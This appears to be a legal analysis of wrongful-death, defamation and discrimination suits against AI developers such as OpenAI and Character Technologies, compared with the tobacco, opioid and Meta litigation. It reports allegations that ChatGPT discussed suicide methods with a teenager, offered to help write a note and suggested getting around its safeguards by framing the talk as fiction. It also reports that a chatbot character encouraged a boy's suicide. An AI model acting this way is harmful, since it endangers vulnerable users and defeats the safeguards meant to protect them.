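The best-known attempt to hold an AI developer liable is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, after whom California named its second chatbot law, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, but no jury has heard their evidence. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's main confidant, discussed suicide methods with him, offered to help write a suicide note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plan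 where his family might see it. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

### Negligence

To win on negligence, the Raines need all four of its elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

The judge decides whether the company had a legal duty to protect this person from this kind of harm. In California, people must generally act with ordinary care, but they have much less obligation to rescue others from dangers they did not create. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can argue that it owed Adam no greater duty than the pastors owed that young man. The Raines can reply that the pastors only failed to prevent a death,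 while ChatGPT made one more likely, and the ruling on duty depends a lot on whether the judge accepts that distinction.

To prove breach, the Raines must show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch ahead of Google. In October 2025 they added that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on suicide, so that ChatGPT was supposed to continue conversations it would once have refused. Internal emails could make this allegation very damaging. But OpenAI may have had a decent reason for the change, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

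Causation is the hardest element to prove in most chatbot cases. In this case, damage is easier to prove than any other element. The parents can claim for the loss of their son's companionship and support, and his estate can seek punitive damages. For punitive damages, California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard of proof than applies to the rest of the case.

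### Three kinds of product defect

Under strict product liability, the Raines need to prove only that a defect in ChatGPT caused Adam's death, not that OpenAI was careless.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit that the maker did not intend, such as a crack in a single bottle. The Raines do not allege one. Users of the same version of ChatGPT talk to essentially the same model, so nobody received a uniquely flawed copy. A plaintiff could argue that a reply that breaks OpenAI's own rules is a manufacturing defect, but a model picks its words partly at random, so even a copy that matches its design perfectly will produce some bad replies. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan instead proposes letting juries infer negligence from certain malfunctions.

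A design defect affects every unit of a product. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove one. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route helps the Raines because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what ChatGPT's design achieves. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists this requirement among the main obstacles to such suits.

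The Raines say a safer design would have ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when a user discusses self-harm, and they point out that it already refuses requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI can answer that ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager might put the teenager in danger, a risk that doesn't arise when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics.

The design claim also affects what evidence the jury hears. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. California does not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines could use the controls to show that a safer ChatGPT was feasible when Adam was using it.

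The remaining theory is failure to warn. A company must warn about dangers it knew of or could have discovered, if ordinary users would not recognise them. The Raines say they would have stepped in if they had known what ChatGPT could do to a teenager. This claim avoids arguments about how a language model ought to work. But a warning on Adam's screen might never have reached his parents, so they need to explain how OpenAI should have told them.

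### OpenAI's answer, and where the case stands

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

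Those 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had built a safeguard that worked as designed, but also that the software detected the danger 100 times and then continued the conversation.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product. Its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested a way around the safeguards by telling Adam that it could discuss suicide for a story. Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that self-harm was unforeseeable, because it had software to detect it.

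*Raine* is now part of a group of coordinated lawsuits. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes *Raine* and cases from several California counties. Under coordination, one judge handles the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, while each family keeps its own claim. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated cases.

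Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints in two days in October, four of them from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped bring a dozen. Tech Justice Law (2026) said one of the October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Lawyers are also adding legal theories. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiff makes the usual design and warning claims and adds "negligent undertaking", the rule that someone who chooses to protect others must do it with reasonable care. Under that theory, deciding to monitor chats for danger could itself create a duty.

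No jury verdict against a chatbot developer over a user's death had been reported by early December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published around late November, describes families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most detailed ruling comes from a case that settled before trial. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his problems to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a character that he could "come home right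 now". The character encouraged him to, and he died by suicide moments afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. All of these facts come from her complaint. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let nearly all of it continue. Her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) covers several of the questions the California judge will face.

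Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product. She noted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not to the extent that they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

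The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. They had compared chatbots with video games and social media without saying which feature was protected. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves content decisions to an AI. Conway left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

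On negligence, Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company had taken on a special responsibility for Sewell, as a hospital does for a patient in its custody. But she found a duty under Florida's general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others must take precautions against it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known about its dangers.

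The claims against Google also went forward. Garcia accused it of helping to build the underlying model and supplying essential computing power. Google had employed both founders, its own staff had studied the dangers of the earlier model, and it later rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Conway distinguished Google's services from those that a company offers to everyone. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe took the ruling as a warning to cloud and hardware providers generally, which probably reads too much into it.

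Only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed outright. In Florida, that claim typically requires offensive physical contact. The alleged conduct also had to be directed at Garcia or happen in front of her, but it was directed at Sewell.

Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether Section 230 protected the company. She also postponed deciding whether a Florida court had power over the founders, who lived elsewhere. Critics wanted an appeals court to review her free-speech analysis immediately. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, calls that analysis "cursory" and explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at this stage. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that Conway refused to allow an early appeal. In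 January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms.

Because of the settlement, no higher court will review the ruling. Other judges can follow Conway if her reasoning persuades them, but they don't have to. Goldman, a law professor, predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway's decision would bring more lawsuits. He thought early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, or might eventually let their lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The number of suits has grown, but neither of those outcomes has happened.

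### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability covers products, but courts have typically seen software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), helps both sides. Two mushroom hunters became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court in California refused to treat the information in the book as a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. ChatGPT can resemble the encyclopedia or the chart, depending on how someone uses it.

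Plaintiffs usually reply, as Garcia did, that they are suing over the design rather than the words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as an extension of reasoning that courts had already applied to social media. But design and words are harder for a judge to separate in a chatbot. A social media company designs the feed while other people write the posts, whereas a chatbot's design mostly shows up in its sentences. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but a habit of flattering users is a design choice that exists only in what the model writes.

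If plaintiffs fail to show that an AI system is a product, they can still sue for negligence, which also covers services. Losing that argument matters even less to attorneys general, because consumer-protection laws generally cover both products and services. It would affect only their product-liability counts, such as Florida's and Arkansas's.

### Causation through someone's own act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and a death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had custody of the person or caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. In California, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one.

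Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not decide the case, and the law does not generally excuse a defendant because the victim was fragile. But the Raines still have to show that ChatGPT made a difference, and nobody can observe how those months would have gone without it. They allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. This could have happened because ChatGPT was making him worse, or because he was getting worse for other reasons and turned to it more often. Expert witnesses will have to argue over which explanation is right, and the wording of particular replies may matter more than the totals. If a jury finds that several causes contributed, California's comparative-fault rules could reduce what OpenAI pays without eliminating it.

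A death is easier to connect to a chatbot when the user was following its advice. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she died from following the schedule, OpenAI could not blame her death on a decision to die, although it could still argue that she should have asked a doctor.

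The connection is weaker when the user attacks someone else. In May 2026, the family of a man killed at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over that shooting, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

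That defence gets weaker once a company has received a specific warning. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. A California judge ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. After a lawsuit that names the user and the likely victim, though, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it did not know about the risk.

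Another group of claims comes from Connecticut, where Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions. Both estates are suing OpenAI. The company asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case because of the overlapping state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and said that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, Courthouse News reported. The two estates' claims are nearly the same, but because the mother never typed anything to ChatGPT, her estate has an advantage with a jury.

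Causation troubles attorneys general mainly in their tort counts and in claims for residents' losses.

### Section 230 and text that the model writes

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. People defamed on Facebook therefore usually have to sue the author of the post. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

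That definition is a serious problem for OpenAI, which has invoked Section 230 in *Raine*. Adam wrote his own messages, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained, wrote the replies. OpenAI can argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to what the user asked, but no other person wrote the sentences that the Raines complain about. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law would not protect AI-written poetry. A remark at a hearing has no legal force, and courts have not settled the question.

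Whether Section 230 protects an AI developer could vary with the task. If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page word for word, the author of the page provided the information, and Section 230 plausibly applies. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers a summary, especially one that introduces an error. On Character.AI, users can write a name and description for a new character, so the company might argue that its users helped create the dialogue. Garcia alleged that even those characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

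Plaintiffs can also argue that a claim about design does not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In November 2025 a California judge again refused to let social media companies use Section 230 as a defense and sent three cases towards trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Those companies had a better argument for Section 230 protection than OpenAI does, because other people write most of what appears on their platforms.

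Section 230 can block a state attorney general's lawsuit just as it can a family's, unless the claim is about the company's own advertising. It exempts federal criminal law but not state criminal law, so a Florida prosecutor who charged OpenAI over ChatGPT's replies might also face a Section 230 defense.

### The First Amendment

Character Technologies had many precedents for its free-speech argument. The company said in its motion to dismiss, quoted in AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Judges worried that artists and publishers would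 censor themselves if they were held liable for how their most vulnerable listeners reacted.

Plaintiffs say a chatbot's output is different from Osbourne's songs because he meant to express something in them, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided what to say to Adam. *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Conway's ruling got this wrong. Her position does look vulnerable, because people use chatbots to read about politics, religion and medicine, and if the output were not speech at all, a government could more easily ban a chatbot from criticising it.

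A court can accept that chatbot output is speech and still allow some claims about it, as courts already do with fraud and defamation. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI company is unlikely to make a similar concession. But a song is also the same for everyone who hears it, while a chatbot replies to one person, whose messages may have just shown that they are in danger.

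The remedy also matters, because an age check or an alert to parents restricts what a company may say much less than a ban on discussing suicide would. The First Amendment defence is also being contested in the Florida State University litigation, where a widow told the court in October 2026 that the amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Attorneys general face the same defence when they challenge how a chatbot talks.

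### Terms of use

Before a jury considers any of these questions, a company may try to keep the case out of court. Many online services make users agree to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without a public hearing or much right of appeal. OpenAI's terms have also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. At the September 2025 Senate hearing where Garcia (2025) testified, another mother, appearing as Jane Doe, said that Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration and cap its liability at $100.

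A minor can generally cancel a contract, and Garcia cancelled any that Sewell had made. Parents can also argue that they never agreed to the terms themselves. California courts have generally let relatives sue for their own loss even if the dead person signed an arbitration agreement, except in some medical cases.

Adults are in a worse position than minors. Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died, and his family blames GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). An adult who survives an injury and sues cannot rely on having been a minor, and may well have accepted the terms. But courts are unlikely to enforce the $100 cap, since they generally do not let sellers use contract terms to escape liability for defective products that physically injure consumers. An arbitration clause is harder to defeat because federal law favours arbitration,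 but in September 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force a group of ChatGPT users to arbitrate claims about its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

These terms do little to stop an attorney general, who never agreed to them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency suing over that worker's treatment. State enforcers can rely on the same reasoning.

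### Harms other than physical injury

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. To win, a defamation plaintiff must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, and did so with some degree of fault.

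OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, before trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the reply as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI had stated in its terms that ChatGPT made mistakes, and the journalist soon established that the story was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was careless. He came close to arguing that releasing any model that produces false information is negligent, which the judge thought would amount to liability without fault. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

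Most of these weaknesses were specific to Walters. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a similar fabrication would have a real injury, and the employer would be a reader who took the statement seriously. Disclaimers would also help OpenAI less in *Raine*. The complaint there is about what ChatGPT encouraged Adam to do, so whether he took its words as fact matters little.

Derek Mobley has got further with discrimination law. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. His lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on federal statutes that were decades old when he sued. They prohibit some practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group even if nobody intended to discriminate, so Mobley can try to prove much of his case with statistics about who was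 rejected.

Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that it could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of screening out applicants. She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim, which could make the case enormous. Mobley may have a very large number of rejections to analyse, whereas Walters had a single false statement and could not prove that it hurt anyone. Mobley also does not have to prove that Workday was careless. But neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and he will have to separate its effect from that of the criteria each employer chose.

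## What did lawsuits achieve against tobacco, opioid and social media companies?

Nearly all the AI cases are pending, so the best evidence on whether suing under older law makes a product safer comes from other industries. States and private plaintiffs sued tobacco, opioid and social media companies under much the same legal theories they now use against OpenAI. All three campaigns led to settlements worth billions of dollars, but how much they reduced the harm is much less clear.

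### Tobacco

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and collected nothing for forty years. They filed about 800 claims and won twice at trial, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts. The companies argued that nobody could prove what had caused a particular person's cancer, and that people who smoked had accepted the risk. OpenAI makes similar arguments about causation and misuse in *Raine*.

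In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, tried a different claim. He sued tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies could hardly argue that it had chosen to smoke. Moore relied on public nuisance and on unjust enrichment, the rule that a person should not keep a gain made unfairly at someone else's expense. Other states added consumer-protection and antitrust claims. Leaked documents suggested that the companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive, which made a jury trial much riskier for them.

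The tobacco companies settled with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for a combined total of about $40 billion. In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. They also agreed to stop using cartoon characters, billboards, public transport advertisements and branded merchandise, and accepted limits on sponsorship and free samples. They closed the industry bodies that had cast doubt on the science on smoking, published internal documents and funded a national anti-smoking foundation.

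The share of American high-school students who smoked rose for most of the 1990s, then fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The settlement probably caused part of the drop, and its effect on prices may have mattered more than its marketing limits. The companies' payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works like a tax. The largest companies passed the cost on almost immediately by raising wholesale prices 45 cents a pack, and teenagers are sensitive to price. But states also raised tobacco taxes and restricted indoor smoking in those years, so nobody can isolate the settlement's effect precisely.

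The companies increased their spending on cigarette advertising and promotion from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Most of the 2003 spending went on discounts, which offset part of the price rise.

The agreement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking, and they mostly didn't. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 30% towards health care, 23% towards budget shortfalls and less than 4% towards tobacco control. More recently, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that states spend less than 3% of their yearly income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing tobacco use.

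### Opioids

Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that it was unlikely to cause addiction. West Virginia sued in 2001 and settled in 2004 for $10 million. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading marketing, and Purdue signed consent judgments with 26 states and the District of Columbia that prohibited deceptive promotion. These judgments did not make Purdue obey the law. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to further federal crimes committed between 2007 and 2017.

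Most of the opioid lawsuits were filed from about 2017 onward, when thousands of cities, counties and states sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. They argued mainly that the companies had created a public nuisance by causing an epidemic and should pay to remedy it. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion over as long as 18 years. Later settlements with pharmacies and other manufacturers brought the total above $50 billion.

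The states had learned from the tobacco lawsuits, so at least 85% of the money that they and their local governments receive from the $26 billion deal must go towards dealing with the opioid epidemic. The distributors must also send data to an independent clearinghouse and block suspicious orders, and Johnson & Johnson must stay out of the opioid business.

These terms came too late to prevent most of the harm. Opioid prescribing fell by almost half between 2012 and 2020, before the companies signed, while many people who were already addicted moved to heroin and illegal fentanyl. Annual deaths from drug overdoses of all kinds rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to about 108,000 in 2022, then fell to about 80,000 in 2024. Treatment and overdose-reversal drugs bought with settlement money may have contributed to that fall, but so may changes in the illegal drug supply. Some pharmacists complained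 that distributors' new limits kept patients from getting medicines they needed. A settlement that made chatbots refuse more questions could similarly keep users from getting information they need.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected the nuisance theory entirely. In November 2021 it reversed a trial judge's 2019 order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that injuries to many individual users are different from interference with a right that the public shares. It added that a manufacturer generally loses control of its product after selling it, and that applying nuisance law could leave companies liable forever. The national settlements survived because the companies still faced thousands of cases in other states and might have lost them.

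### The states' case against Meta

Meta's case is the closest precedent for AI because Meta, like OpenAI, runs an online service that it can redesign at any time and that many teenagers use every day. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon its plans for a children's version of Instagram (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Newspapers then reported that the company knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general investigated (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

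A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court on October 24, 2023. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) summarises their claims. The states alleged that Meta had broken their laws against unfair and deceptive practices by designing Facebook and Instagram to "ensnare youth and teens" and misleading the public about the dangers. They also alleged that Meta had broken the federal children's privacy law by collecting data from children under 13. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states. Meta argued that Section 230 barred the federal case, but an appeals court ruled that it had no power to consider that question yet.

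The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies had found harmful experiences among young users at much higher rates than the company admitted publicly. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and accused him of publicly promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app when few teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta had calculated that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts considered that figure unlikely or impossible, but it shows how much penalties can depend on how a judge counts violations.

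Meta settled in the second week of the trial, after more than two years of negotiations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on August 26, the day the parties filed it, and entered a final judgment, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). She had to decide whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and lawful, not whether Meta had broken the law. Meta made no admission and maintained in the joint motion that its actions "were reasonable and lawful at all times". A judge in an AI case therefore cannot cite the settlement as a ruling that addictive design is unfair.

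Meta's $17 billion settlement resolves claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). Meta's count of 52 attorneys general apparently includes Texas, which got a separate award. New Mexico had already won its own case. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier refused to join and called the payments "peanuts", according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

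### What Meta agreed to change

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default overnight or during school hours;
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
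- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised;
- a response from Meta within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Most of these protections depend on Meta knowing a user's age, so the company must use stronger age checks to find teenagers who claim to be adults and to remove children under 13. The judgment also prohibits Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features.

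Most of Meta's obligations under the settlement last ten years. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general, with summaries for the public. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the deal. A parent whose child gets around the time limit cannot sue Meta for violating the settlement, but individuals and school districts keep the claims they already had.

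The auditor is a big improvement on Purdue's 2007 judgments, but the audits last only five years, according to Fortune (2026). After that, the attorneys general will have to find violations through complaints, whistleblowers and their own investigations.

EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that much of the agreement only makes Meta deliver what it already claimed to offer through its Teen Accounts, or repeats what some states' laws already require. The privacy group also objects that Meta can keep using behavioural data to hold teenagers' attention, and that teenagers must opt in to the non-personalised feed. The second objection seems stronger. A court order that makes an existing promise enforceable is useful when the promise was unreliable, but if few teenagers pressed a button to take a break, there is little reason to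 expect many to turn off a feed they enjoy.

Nobody yet knows whether these changes will improve teenagers' mental health. The two-hour limit is the most promising because it applies unless a parent changes it, but a teenager can move to TikTok when Instagram locks. Only Congress can make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform, said Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

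### How much $17.1 billion costs Meta

Meta will pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The maximum is about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or less than 1% a year over the decade. Meta owes about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and make matching payments. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". Meta's share price rose on the day.

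The after-tax cost may be lower still. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the states must classify at least half of the payments as restitution and remediation, which companies can generally deduct from their taxable income. The first payment was due by September 26, 2026, and the next is due in January 2027, although a state that sued in its own courts must wait for the judgment there. The settlement suggests uses such as crisis lines but does not require them. California's legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the state's share, so some of it could fill budget gaps, as the tobacco money did.

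A company that earns more from teenagers' attention than it pays in penalties has little financial reason to change its design. The conduct terms matter more here than the penalties because Meta has to follow them even if they are unprofitable. Engstrom thought some of them would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

### The cases that reached a verdict

Unlike the multistate coalition, private plaintiffs and New Mexico won verdicts. A woman identified as K.G.M. sued in Los Angeles, saying that social media had addicted her in childhood and worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek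 New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026).

To prove causation, K.G.M. had to meet the same substantial-factor test that the Raines face. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that Section 230 did not bar the claims (Mealey's, *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). In June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Meta and YouTube appealed in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026).

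A $6 million verdict is trivial to either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand verdicts of that size would total $6 billion.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 for deceptive and unfair practices and for public nuisance. A jury decided the deceptive and unfair practices claim in March 2026 and set a $375 million penalty. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim in May without a jury, and the state asked him for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). In August he found a nuisance and ordered Meta to put $567 million into a five-year fund, including $420 million for treatment for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). The penalty punishes past conduct, while the fund pays to repair its effects. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares this to the difference between a fine and an environmental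 clean-up.

Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PBS. But he refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, set no deadline for the changes he did order, and could protect only children in New Mexico. The order also lacks the independent auditor that other states obtained by negotiating, according to Swift (2026). Meta is contesting both the penalty and the nuisance ruling. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do, KANW (2026) reported.

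New Mexico got far more money per resident by going to trial than California did by settling. New Mexico's $942 million is roughly $450 per resident, while California's guaranteed share of the multistate settlement, about $1.5 billion, is less than $40 per resident. But New Mexico could lose the full amount on appeal. California's payments are already due, and its conduct terms take effect within months.

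The first school district case ended in a settlement, so it provides almost no evidence of how a jury would decide the others. Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky, wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to deal with the effects of social media on its students. Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled on undisclosed terms in May 2026, weeks before trial (Ortutay, 2026, *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*). About 1,200 other districts are still suing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the companies' theoretical liability to them at almost $400 billion, according to Claims Journal.

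### The delay between harm and remedy

| Industry | Starting point | Main state suits begin | Main settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
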